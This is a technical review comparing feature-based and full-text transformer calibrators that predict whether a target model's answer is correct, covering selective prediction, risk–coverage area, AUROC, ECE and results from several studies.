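# Full-text transformer calibrators compared with feature-based calibrators for predicting whether a model's answer is correct

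## Predicting whether a model's answer is correct

A calibrator is a model that estimates how likely it is that another model, the target model, has answered a question correctly. The target model might be a reading-comprehension system, a text classifier or a chatbot. The calibrator outputs one number per question, and the people running the system use it to decide whether to show the answer or pass the question to a human expert.

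There are two main kinds of calibrator. A feature-based calibrator uses a few numbers, such as the target model's highest output probabilities and the length of the passage, and is usually a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) or a similar method. A full-text calibrator is a transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, and takes the raw text as input. Text holds far more information than a few numbers, which could give the transformer an advantage, but some of those numbers describe what the target model did, which the text of the question does not. A fair comparison has to start from what information each calibrator receives and how it is scored.

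Terminology varies between papers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, use "correctness model" for any system that outputs a probability that an answer is correct, and researchers often call a calibrator that sees only the question an "assessor". "Calibration" also has an older sense, making stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, point out that sorting answers into right and wrong is a related but different goal.

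### The task and its training data

Ye and Durrett define a label t that equals 1 if the target model's answer f(x) to an input x equals the true answer y, and 0 otherwise. The calibrator estimates P(t = 1) from whatever information it receives, which never includes y, since y is used only to make the labels.

The label t depends on both the question and the target model. An easy question gets t = 0 if the target model answers it incorrectly, and may get t = 1 with a better model. Predicting t is therefore different from detecting hard or unanswerable questions, though difficulty is a useful signal.

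To train a calibrator, a developer sets aside questions with known answers, runs the target model on them, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits the calibrator to the marks. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, did this for a target model that answers by picking out a span of a passage. They trained their calibrator, a random forest with seven input features, on 1,600 questions from SQuAD (a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages) and 1,600 from a different dataset, and used 800 more for tuning. The target model had not been trained on any of these questions. A model usually does better on questions it was trained on than on new ones, so a calibrator fitted to the target model's training questions would predict too few errors.

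Marking an answer is easy when it is a class label and harder when it is text. Kamath and colleagues required an exact match with a reference answer. Kamath (2020) shows in *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, that some of the calibrator's apparent overconfidence came from acceptable answers that were marked wrong because their boundaries differed from the reference span. For longer answers, researchers now often use a language model as the marker. Xiao and colleagues let their target models write freely, 198 tokens on average, and gave a judge model the true answers to mark against. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) includes a typical judge prompt, which gives the question, the true answer and the predicted answer and allows only "YES" or "NO" in reply. If the judge makes systematic mistakes,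 the calibrator will learn to predict those too.

### What a calibrator can see

| Input | Feature-based calibrator | Full-text calibrator | Open to a question-only calibrator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Its length | Every word | Yes |
| Context passage, if any | Its length | Every word | Yes |
| Answer text | Its length, or the predicted label | Every word, if answer-aware | No |
| Output probabilities | The highest few | Usually absent | No |
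| Internal activations | Possible, as a long list of numbers | Usually absent | No |

A question-only calibrator receives the task input but not the target model's answer, so it can run before the target model does. An answer-aware calibrator also receives the answer. For multiple-choice questions, Xiao and colleagues use two answer-aware versions of their calibrator, one that receives only the letter the target model chose and one that receives the whole written response. The whole response includes the model's phrasing, so the calibrator can detect hedging that the letter alone doesn't show.

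*LLM Microscope* (2025) feeds a simple classifier the question, the answer and the target model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it runs. Activations are available only to someone with access to the model's internals.

The table also shows a problem with the best-known head-to-head test. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared random forests, which received input lengths and the target model's probabilities, with a transformer calibrator, which received the input text. Because both the learning method and the information differed, a win for the forests could mean that they are better suited to the task, or only that the probabilities predict errors better than the input text does.

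Anyone who builds a calibrator also has to show that it improves on doing nothing. The usual baseline is MaxProb, which takes the target model's highest output probability as the confidence:

c(x) = max f(y′ | x), over all candidate answers y′.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the model's top probability as a confidence score, but warned that the raw probability is misleading in isolation. This method needs no extra model or data. Free text has no single top probability, because the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) and many wordings can express the same answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested several substitutes, including the uncertainty of the least certain token and the total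 uncertainty over all tokens.

### Selective prediction

Confidence scores are mainly used for selective prediction, in which the system answers when its confidence reaches a threshold γ and abstains otherwise. Kamath traces the idea to a 1957 character-recognition system with a "rejection channel" for ambiguous inputs. Two quantities describe any choice of threshold.

coverage = questions answered / all questions

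risk = wrong answers given / questions answered

Lowering γ raises coverage and usually raises risk. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold, and the area under it is a single score for the whole ranking.

Suppose a target model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Calibrators A and B each rank the ten answers from most to least likely to be correct, and the system goes through each ranking from the top.

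| Questions answered | Coverage | Next answer in A | Risk under A | Next answer in B | Risk under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | right | 0% | wrong | 33.3% |
| 4 | 40% | right | 0% | right | 25.0% |
| 5 | 50% | right | 0% | right | 20.0% |
| 6 | 60% | right | 0% | wrong | 33.3% |
| 7 | 70% | wrong | 14.3% | right | 28.6% |
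| 8 | 80% | right | 12.5% | right | 25.0% |
| 9 | 90% | wrong | 22.2% | right | 22.2% |
| 10 | 100% | wrong | 30.0% | wrong | 30.0% |

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) computes the area as the average risk over all thresholds, which gives 7.9% for A and 21.7% for B. The target model and the risk at full coverage are the same in both cases, and only the order of the answers differs. At 60% coverage, A's users have seen no wrong answers, while B's have seen two in six. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as an estimate of the expected risk when the coverage is picked at random.

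### How low the area can go

An area of 21.7% is hard to interpret without knowing the range of possible areas. Let R be the target model's error rate on the whole test set. If the ranking is random, the answers above any threshold are a random sample, so the expected risk is R at every coverage and the area is R. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) use this as the upper reference point in *When should we trust the annotation?*, a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra.

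The lower one is not zero. A perfect ranking puts every right answer above every wrong one, so risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 1 − R. After that the system has only wrong answers left to give. At coverage x the wrong answers make up x − (1 − R) of the test set, and the risk is that amount divided by x. Integrating from 1 − R to 1 gives

minimum area = R + (1 − R) ln(1 − R).

For R = 0.3813, Kamath reports a minimum area of 8.43%, which no calibrator for that target model could improve on. A calibrator that scored 38.13% would be useless. The formula gives 8.42%, slightly less than the sum over a finite test set. The gap is larger when there are few questions. In the ten-question example, the best attainable area is 6.5%, while the formula gives 5.0%. On 10,000 test images, Geifman and colleagues found 4.802% by the sum and 4.800% by the integral.

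Both reference points change with R, so the raw area depends on the quality of both the calibrator and the target model. A very accurate target model will have a low area with any calibrator. Jürgens and colleagues therefore rescale the area so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random. On that scale, A scores 0.06 and B scores 0.65. Scores can exceed 1, since some uncertainty scores do worse than random, as output length did on several task sets tested by Ye and colleagues.

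### AUROC

The other common score for a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten-question example has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking A orders 20 of them correctly (AUROC 0.95) and ranking B orders 13 correctly (0.62).

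A calibrator cannot get a high AUROC just because the target model is usually right. Gemma3-27B, one of the models Xiao and colleagues studied, answers 78.8% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. A calibrator that always predicted "correct" would be right 78.8% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC and the risk–coverage area can disagree widely. Take a ranking C with its wrong answers in first, eighth and tenth place. Like B, it orders 13 of the 21 pairs correctly, so the two have the same AUROC. But C's risk–coverage area is 33.7%, which is worse than random. Most of this area comes from the wrong answer in first place, which adds 29 percentage points because it counts in the risk at every coverage, whereas a wrong answer in last place adds one.

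Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this steep penalty as a defect. They propose dividing the number of wrong answers given by the total number of questions instead of the number answered. This softens the penalty, and on five of six datasets it changes the ranking of the methods they compared. The steep penalty can be defended, since a cautious system shows only its most confident answers and users will see any errors among them. In a small test set, though, a single unlucky error can dominate the score.

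AUROC can miss useful improvements because it weighs the whole ranking evenly, including parts that no working system would use for a decision. Ye and colleagues found an example in models that call software functions. Computing confidence only from the tokens that carry meaning left AUROC almost unchanged, but abstention removed more errors on all ten of their task sets because the most uncertain outputs were better ordered. It is better to report both AUROC and the errors removed by abstention, and a small difference in either is weak evidence.

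### Right order, wrong probabilities

Neither score checks whether the probabilities are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) does. The recipe, as *Attended Temperature Scaling* (2018) sets it out, is to sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and actual accuracy, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each bin:

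ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a calibrator outputs 0.60 for each of the seven right answers and 0.40 for each of the three wrong ones. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. But its ECE is 0.40, because both bins are off by 0.40: all the answers at 0.60 are right and all those at 0.40 are wrong. A calibrator that outputs 0.70 for all ten questions has an ECE of zero, because seven of the ten answers are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it cannot help anyone choose which answers to show.

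Xiao and colleagues trained a calibrator on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where its AUROC was 0.896 and its ECE was 0.105. They then adjusted the output probabilities using 5% of the TriviaQA data, and ECE fell to 0.031 while AUROC stayed at 0.896. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so an adjustment that keeps them in the same order cannot change it. Such adjustments can be very simple. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single constant, was often the most effective of the methods it tested.

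A poor ECE is easy to fix with some marked answers to the relevant kind of question, but a poor ranking is not, so ranking scores should carry more weight when comparing two kinds of calibrator. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which is why Xiao and colleagues report a second calibration measure.

### What papers mean by "AUC"

Many papers report an "AUC" ("area under the curve"), but the curve differs between papers. Kamath and colleagues and Varshney and colleagues use the risk–coverage curve, where a lower area is better. Ye and Durrett plot F1, a measure of word overlap with the true answer, against coverage, so a higher area is better. *ReDAct* (2026), on AI agents that defer decisions when uncertain, plots answer quality against the share of predictions rejected, and a higher area is again better. In other papers, "AUC" often just means AUROC.

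The random forest of Kamath and colleagues has an "AUC" of 18.47 in their own paper and 76.8 in one of Ye and Durrett's tests. Comparing the two figures doesn't show whether the method got better or worse, because the datasets and target models differ, and lower is better on one scale while higher is better on the other.

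## The case for a few derived features

The main argument for building calibrators from a few derived numbers is that a target model's output probabilities come from the same run as its answer, so they carry information about how the model handled that question. A calibrator that receives only the text has to infer this from the wording.

Using a few derived features may also reduce overfitting when training data is scarce. Every training example needs an answer marked right or wrong, and a developer moving into a new subject may have only a few hundred. With so few examples, a full-text calibrator can learn patterns in the text that fit the sample by chance. If the target model missed four of the five training questions about rivers, the calibrator may learn to lower its score for every question about rivers. A random forest that receives only seven numbers cannot learn that rule because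 it never sees the words.

These arguments are separate, and the evidence for them is uneven. The argument about information would equally favour a transformer that received the probabilities along with the text. The argument about small samples favours a small model whatever its inputs, but only if the transformer overfits, and few of the experiments below tested whether it does.

### Seven features on mixed questions

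Kamath and colleagues wanted a confidence score for a system that receives some questions like those in its training data and some unlike them. Their target model was BERT-base, an early transformer, which they trained on SQuAD. They took unfamiliar questions from five other datasets: NewsQA (news articles), TriviaQA and SearchQA (both with web snippets as passages), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and Natural Questions. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, between 40% and 48% on four of the other datasets, and 18% on SearchQA.

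In each experiment, one of the five datasets was "known", meaning the developer had some labelled examples of it, and another was "unknown". This gave 20 pairings. The random forest was trained on equal numbers of SQuAD and known questions, and the test set mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from the unknown dataset. Its seven features were the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer and the five highest output probabilities.

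The table gives averages over the 20 pairings. Coverage at 80% accuracy is the largest share of questions the system can answer while keeping 80% of its answers right.

| Method | Risk–coverage area | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, with the known data added to the target model's training | 19.61 | 51.8% | 22.8% |
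| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known data | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 9.64 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

With the same target model, the calibrator let the system answer 56.1% of questions instead of 48.2%. This gain is useful for a method that takes almost no time to train, but it is modest, closing only about a fifth of the gap in area between MaxProb and a perfect ranking.

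The second row of the table is relevant to developers who can afford only a few marked answers. Using the known examples to train the target model itself helped less than using them to train a calibrator. Training on 2,000 examples from one dataset raised accuracy on that dataset (from 43% to 55% for Natural Questions) but usually did little for the others. Retraining worked better when the developer could get examples of the questions users would ask. Retraining the target model and using MaxProb then gave an area of 16.35, lower than the calibrator's 17.87. The case for the calibrator is therefore strongest when the developer cannot foresee the new questions or cannot retrain the target model.

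### Why MaxProb fails on a mixture

MaxProb did badly here because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy on different datasets. When the target model's top probability was 0.6, its answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% on the other datasets. MaxProb would therefore rank a NewsQA answer with a probability of 0.65 above a SQuAD answer with 0.60, although the NewsQA answer is much more likely to be wrong.

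Part of this miscalibration comes from how answers are scored. SQuAD supplies one reference answer per question for training but accepts several in testing, so the model was right more often than its probabilities implied. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer, MaxProb became well calibrated on SQuAD but was still overconfident on the other datasets.

Nearly all the extra questions that the calibrator answered were familiar ones, from SQuAD. At 80% accuracy, SQuAD questions were 62% of those that MaxProb answered and 68% of those that the calibrator answered. Given the coverage figures, MaxProb answered roughly 2,400 of the 4,000 SQuAD questions and 1,480 of the 4,000 unfamiliar ones, while the calibrator answered roughly 3,000 and 1,450. MaxProb needed a high threshold to exclude wrong answers to unfamiliar questions, and that threshold also excluded many correct answers to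 familiar ones.

This is why the calibrator's advantage depends on the mixture of questions. When Kamath and colleagues tested on SQuAD alone, or on unfamiliar questions alone, the calibrator and MaxProb had almost the same area. A developer whose users all ask one kind of question should not expect the improvement in the table.

The calibrator appears to do more than detect which dataset a question came from. Kamath and colleagues trained the same kind of random forest, on the same features, to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and used that prediction as the confidence. The area was 24.23, worse than MaxProb. The target model answers many unfamiliar questions correctly, and a detector of unfamiliar questions rejects those too.

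The calibrator beat MaxProb in every pairing, and by a wider margin when the known and unknown datasets were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA helped each other most. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because none of the others focuses on questions that combine several facts.

### What each feature adds

To find out which of the seven features mattered, Kamath and colleagues removed them and retrained the calibrator.

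| Features | Risk–coverage area | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 18.47 | 56.1% |
| Without the top probability | 18.61 | 55.5% |
| Without the second to fifth probabilities | 19.11 | 54.3% |
| Without any probabilities | 26.41 | 24.6% |
| Without passage length | 19.79 | 51.7% |
| Without answer length | 18.60 | 55.7% |

The probabilities matter most by far. Without them the area rises to 26.41, well above MaxProb's 20.54. A random ranking would score about 40, so the two lengths help somewhat, but much less than a single probability.

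Removing only the top probability makes little difference, because the next four largely make up for it. For example, if the second to fifth probabilities are all tiny, the first is probably large. All five together also show whether the remaining probability is concentrated on one strong alternative or spread over many weak ones, which the top probability alone does not show.

Passage length is the only other feature with a clear effect. A longer passage contains more possible answers, which makes the task harder. Length also differs between datasets, so it helps the forest estimate how likely an answer with a probability of 0.6 is to be correct. This second use fails on unfamiliar questions whose passages are as long as SQuAD's.

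The discarded features are relevant to the worry about accidental patterns. In Kamath's master's thesis, adding question length raised the area from 18.47 to 18.51, and adding word overlap between question and passage raised it to 18.57. The suggested explanation is that such cues change meaning from one dataset to another. A long question in SQuAD has more words to match against the passage, so the target model is more likely to find the answer. A long question in HotpotQA may join two conditions with "and", which a model trained on SQuAD handles badly. A calibrator that learned from SQuAD that long questions are easy would then be wrong on HotpotQA.

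If this is right, it applies more strongly to a full-text calibrator, which could pick up thousands of such cues. But the evidence is weak. The two changes are at most a tenth of a point, and coverage at 90% accuracy rose very slightly when Kamath added the features. The features neither helped nor hurt noticeably here, and no experiment tested the explanation directly.

Kamath and colleagues also did not compare their forest with a calibrator that reads text. They tried replacing the forest with logistic regression and a small neural network, and both did slightly worse, but these presumably received the same kind of derived features. The experiment shows that a calibrator works better with seven numbers than with one, but not whether reading the text would work better than using those seven numbers.

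The calibrator's mistakes suggest that using the text itself could help. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a calibrator trained with NewsQA rejected a correct answer to a TriviaQA question. In 45, the target model had to link a phrase to something named much earlier in the passage or in its title. In 16, the text used wording unusual for SQuAD or NewsQA, such as "said bye bye" for "banned". None of the seven features describes either property directly. In another 25, the passage did not contain enough evidence for the answer, so low confidence was reasonable.

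A calibrator can also use more than one set of output probabilities from the target model. Kamath and colleagues ran the model 30 times per question with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called test-time dropout, and averaged the probability of the answer. The average alone, with no calibrator, had an area of 18.35, slightly better than the seven-feature forest. A forest that used these averaged probabilities, with their variance as an additional feature, reached 17.31 and answered 60.0% of questions at 80% accuracy. This method requires 30 runs per question and access to the model's internals.

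### Features from explanations

Ye and Durrett kept the random forest but gave it features that describe which words the target model relied on. They derived these from LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each word influences a prediction. Both need only the model's outputs, so they work on a model that a developer can query but not inspect.

The procedure starts by making many copies of the input with different words masked out and running the target model on each copy f(z), where zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is masked. It then fits a simple linear model

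g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

to the target model's outputs, by minimising the weighted squared difference between f(z) and g(z) plus a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficient φᵢ is the estimated influence of word i. LIME gives most weight to copies that are close to the original input, while SHAP gives most weight to copies with very few or very many visible words.

A passage has hundreds of words, and different passages have different words, so the coefficients cannot go straight into a random forest. Ye and Durrett therefore added them up by type of word. For example, one feature is the total influence of proper nouns in the question, and another is the total influence of verbs in the passage. This gives 78 influence features. The forest also uses 78 features for the word types themselves and the original seven, for a total of 163.

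Proper nouns show why derived features might work. One of the test sets, SQuAD-Adv, adds a misleading sentence to each SQuAD passage that resembles the question but usually names the wrong person or place. If the names in the question strongly influenced the target model's prediction, the model is less likely to have taken its answer from the misleading sentence, so the answer is more likely to be right.

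The target model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on SQuAD. Unlike Kamath and colleagues, Ye and Durrett trained each calibrator on questions from the dataset they would test it on. They used 500 questions for each calibrator and averaged the scores over 20 random splits. The scores are areas under the curve of F1 against coverage, so higher is better.

| Method | Number of features | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
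|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 1 | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Seven features | 7 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Seven features and word types | 85 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same, with SHAP | 163 | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| The same, with LIME | 163 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

LIME features improved on the seven-feature design by 7.1 points on SQuAD-Adv, 2.1 on TriviaQA and 1.4 on HotpotQA. The gain is large only on SQuAD-Adv, which adds a misleading sentence to the passage to fool the target model. That sentence hardly changes the passage's length, so the length feature that helped Kamath and colleagues is of little use there.

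Word types describe only the input, and they added little on their own. Most of the improvement came from the influence scores, which describe what the model did with the input. This supports the view that a calibrator needs information about the target model.

A calibrator with few features can still fit poorly when training examples are scarce. With 100 training examples, the seven-feature forest scored 74.8 on TriviaQA and 75.2 on HotpotQA, below MaxProb on both. The 163-feature forest did better because its features were more informative, scoring 77.2 and 76.5, above MaxProb on both. Later researchers have added text embeddings or ratings of what each question demands.

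In one case, the target model's probabilities were nearly useless. Ye and Durrett took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and applied it to QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The model was right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. A calibrator that used its class probabilities predicted its errors with 56.7% accuracy. Adding word types, split by whether each word appeared in both sentences, raised this to 74.0%, and LIME features raised it only to 75.0%. But with two possible answers, knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, so this calibrator was in effect doing the task itself. The target model's scores can provide most of the useful information only when the model has some ability at the task.

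To compute the extra features, Ye and Durrett ran the target model on 2,048 masked copies of each reading-comprehension question and about 512 of each sentence pair. They acknowledge that needing so many queries limits the method, and suggest it for cases where the developer does not pay per query. A developer who can retrain the target model may not need the method. Training the target model further on the same 500 examples and using MaxProb as the confidence score gave 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA, far above any calibrator in the table. The LIME calibrator stayed slightly ahead only on TriviaQA, at 78.7 against 77.6.

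### Getting more from few labels

A developer can put more information into each label instead of adding features. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) did this in *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems* with a difficulty score for each question. They averaged the probability that the target model gave to the true answer after each round of its training and subtracted the average from 1, so a question that the model answered correctly from early on gets a low score. They combined this score with the model's top probability to replace each right-or-wrong label with a number, above 0.5 for a right answer and below 0.5 for a wrong one. A random forest then learned to predict the number from the top probability, the predicted label and simple properties of the text. The difficulty score is used only to make the training labels, so nobody has to compute it for a new question.

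The method closed 15.8% of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ranking on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs like those in the target model's training data. A forest trained on plain labels closed 9.0%. On a stress test of altered sentence pairs, the method closed 5.6% of the gap and the plain-label forest closed 0.6%. The two forests also had different features, so the new labels may explain only part of the difference.

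In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2021), Jiang, Araki and colleagues compared temperature scaling, which has one parameter, with boosted decision trees that received the model's confidence, the entropy of its candidate answers, the perplexity of the input (how unexpected the model finds the text) and the lengths of input and output. They fitted both methods on some datasets and tested them on others. On the harder multiple-choice test, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.144 to 0.075, and the trees cut it to 0.088. On questions answered from a passage, the trees were slightly better, at 0.103 against 0.107. The additional features therefore gave little or no improvement in ECE over temperature scaling, though the trees may have ranked answers better, which ECE does not measure.

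The argument from scarce labels also applies to AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and are expensive to run and grade. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) reduce an agent's whole run to 48 numbers computed from its token probabilities, such as how confidence changes between steps and how unstable it is within a step. A logistic regression turns these into the probability that the agent's answer is correct. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the version that keeps only the most useful features had an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.692 for the average token probability over the whole run.

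Zhang and colleagues also tested the claim that small models are safer on small samples. With 100 to 400 training runs from SimpleQA, their logistic regression had lower average error than a small transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of sequence network), and its error varied much less. This is direct evidence that the two networks overfit, but neither was a full-text calibrator. Both read sequences of token probabilities and learned their few thousand parameters from scratch. A pretrained language model has already learned a lot about text and might need fewer examples.

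The calibrator transferred poorly to a new task despite having few parameters. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on SimpleQA and applied it to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its AUROC was 0.629, compared with 0.706 for one trained on GPQA itself, and its ECE was three times as high.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested the 48-feature design on coding agents, with three models and three kinds of task. In all nine combinations, the 48 features gave a higher AUROC than a single averaged probability, and a calibrator built on the model's internal activations gave a higher AUROC than the 48 features. For the largest model on database queries, AUROC was 0.624 with the averaged probability, 0.743 with the 48 features and 0.842 with activations.

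This counts against relying on output probabilities alone, but it fits the broader case for derived features. The calibrators that read activations were also logistic regressions, one with 28 inputs and the other with 64, and every input described the target model's own processing. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) also supports that case. Removing the activations for the question's words from a calibrator's training barely reduced its performance, while removing those for the answer's words reduced it most, lowering AUROC by up to 0.032.

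## The case for reading the full text

A full-text calibrator receives the text of the question and the passage, which shows what the question is about, which names it mentions and whether the passage covers them. Output probabilities and lengths don't show any of this. Training determines which parts of the text matter to the calibrator's prediction.

### How to build one

Varshney and colleagues built their full-text calibrator from BERT-base, the same model that they used as the target. The recipe is a standard one for classifying text:

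1. Join the text fields, such as the question and the passage, into one sequence, with a special marker at the start and another between the fields.
2. Split the sequence into tokens. BERT accepts at most 512, so a long passage loses its end.
3. Run the tokens through BERT, which turns each one into a vector of 768 numbers. In each of 12 layers, the vectors take in information from one another. The final vector at the start marker, h, serves as a summary of the whole input.
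4. Attach a two-way output, which computes one score for "right" (z₁ = w₁·h + b₁) and one for "wrong" (z₀ = w₀·h + b₀), and convert the scores into a probability, p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀)).
5. Train on held-out questions with right-or-wrong labels t, minimising the cross-entropy loss −t ln p − (1 − t) ln(1 − p).

For a new question, p is the confidence.

The loss is small when the calibrator gives a high probability to what actually happened. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.92 at a confidence of 0.6 and 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9. Minimizing the loss also moves p towards the true frequency of correct answers. Suppose the calibrator cannot distinguish between certain questions, so it gives them all the same p, and the target model answers 70% of them correctly. The average loss on those questions, −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.7.

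Training adjusts all of the network's roughly 110 million weights, only 1,538 of which belong to the new output layer. The calibrator can therefore pick up cues that nobody thought of, but with few labels it can also pick up false ones. A design that needs less computation leaves BERT unchanged and trains only a small classifier on the summary vector. In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) tried this with boosted decision trees, which took a few minutes to train.

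### Tuning a language model to answer "yes" or "no"

More recent calibrators use a language model, prompted in words, to predict whether the target model is correct. In the question-only version that Xiao and colleagues trained, the prompt contains the target model's name, the question and a request for "yes" or "no" on whether that model will respond correctly. Each training example ends with the true label, and the confidence is the probability of "yes" as the next token. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, for one pass through about 10,000 labeled questions, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

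Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, used the letters A (answer now) and S (seek more information) in place of "yes" and "no", and converted the model's scores for the two letters into a probability with the formula in step 4. The mathematics is the same as for BERT, but the two-way output added to BERT starts with random weights, while a language model already has weights for every token, including "yes" and "no". It can therefore produce a useful confidence without training. Across the paper's four models and three datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.79 before training and from 0.77 to 0.86 after it.

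Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared a classifier on frozen features, LoRA with a separate output, and LoRA with the question posed in words. The last worked best, especially when the target model wrote free-form answers. They also penalised the calibrator for moving far from the original model's predictions, which cut average ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%.

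Kapoor and colleagues found that about 1,000 labeled examples were enough for their calibrators to beat methods that need no training, and that the gains slowed after about 5,000. This suggests that a large calibrator does not necessarily overfit a small sample. But these calibrators also received the target model's answer, and the researchers did not compare them with a random forest trained on the same 1,000 examples.

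### What the words can reveal

Zhang, Gong and Choi give two examples of what a calibrator could learn from text: that a question concerns a rare person or place, and that the question and passage share few words. The target model is more likely to be wrong about a rare name because the name probably appeared seldom in its training data, and more likely to be wrong when few words are shared because it has to recognise a paraphrase. Neither problem necessarily affects the passage's length, and the target model may be confident despite both.

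A calibrator can also learn which subjects the target model is bad at. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to keeping a spreadsheet of how often a friend makes mistakes in each language she speaks. Someone who recognises the language can then estimate the chance of a mistake without understanding it.

One experiment by Li and colleagues separates content from length. They used questions that require three facts, each from a different paragraph, and varied which of those paragraphs the target model received, adding irrelevant ones to keep the total at three. On questions where each fact leads to the next, the model almost never succeeded without the last paragraph. Given the first two and an irrelevant one, it was right 6% of the time. Confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 after. A count of paragraphs could not have helped predict correctness, because it was always three. However, the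 experiment does not show that text predicts correctness better than output probabilities do, because the baselines did not include the probability of the target model's answer.

Developers also don't have to choose features for a full-text calibrator. Varshney and colleagues needed one feature list for reading comprehension and another for sentence pairs, but their full-text calibrator took the input as it was for both.

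Because a question-only calibrator runs before the target model, a system can use its output to skip a question the model is likely to get wrong, send it to a stronger model, or gather more evidence before answering. Li and colleagues have medical diagnosis in mind, where the alternative to answering is to order another test.

The calibrator also needs no access to the target model's internals, only a set of its marked answers. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 27 billion weights to predict the success of Kimi K2.6, a different company's model. On all three datasets, its error was no higher than that of Kimi K2.6 trained to predict its own success. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights did clearly worse. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's success on MMLU questions about as accurately as Llama3-70B did, at 78.2% against 77.6%. This is weak evidence, though,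 because always predicting success would have been right 78.3% of the time.

### The information argument

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer the full text. Suppose the target model is fixed and deterministic, so that the same input x always gives the same answer and the same scores. Lengths, probabilities and any other features are then a function of the input, φ(x). Whatever rule g a feature-based calibrator applies to φ(x), a calibrator that receives x could compute φ(x) for itself and apply the same rule. So the best possible rule on the text can do no worse than the best possible rule on the features:

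min over r of E[loss(r(x), t)] ≤ min over g of E[loss(g(φ(x)), t)].

A full-text calibrator can do better than a feature-based one when the feature map φ discards useful information from the input x. Suppose two questions have 120-word passages and identical output probabilities. A calibrator that uses only passage length and output probabilities must give them the same confidence, even if the target model gets one right and the other wrong. This follows from the data processing inequality in information theory, which implies that processing x can lose information about whether the answer is correct but cannot add any.

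This holds only if the input x is complete. If the target model reads a passage, x must include that passage. If the model searches the web, the question alone determines the scores only while the search index stays the same.

The inequality compares ideal predictors, and an ideal text reader would be very hard to build because it would have to predict the target model's answer and determine whether that answer is correct. A calibrator that could do this for every question could often produce the right answer itself.

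*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) explains the gap with intercepted messages in code. The messages contain a great deal of information about an opponent's plans, but an analyst who cannot break the code can use none of it. The paper therefore measures information relative to a family V of predictors that someone could actually use:

usable information = (lowest loss in V without x) − (lowest loss in V with x).

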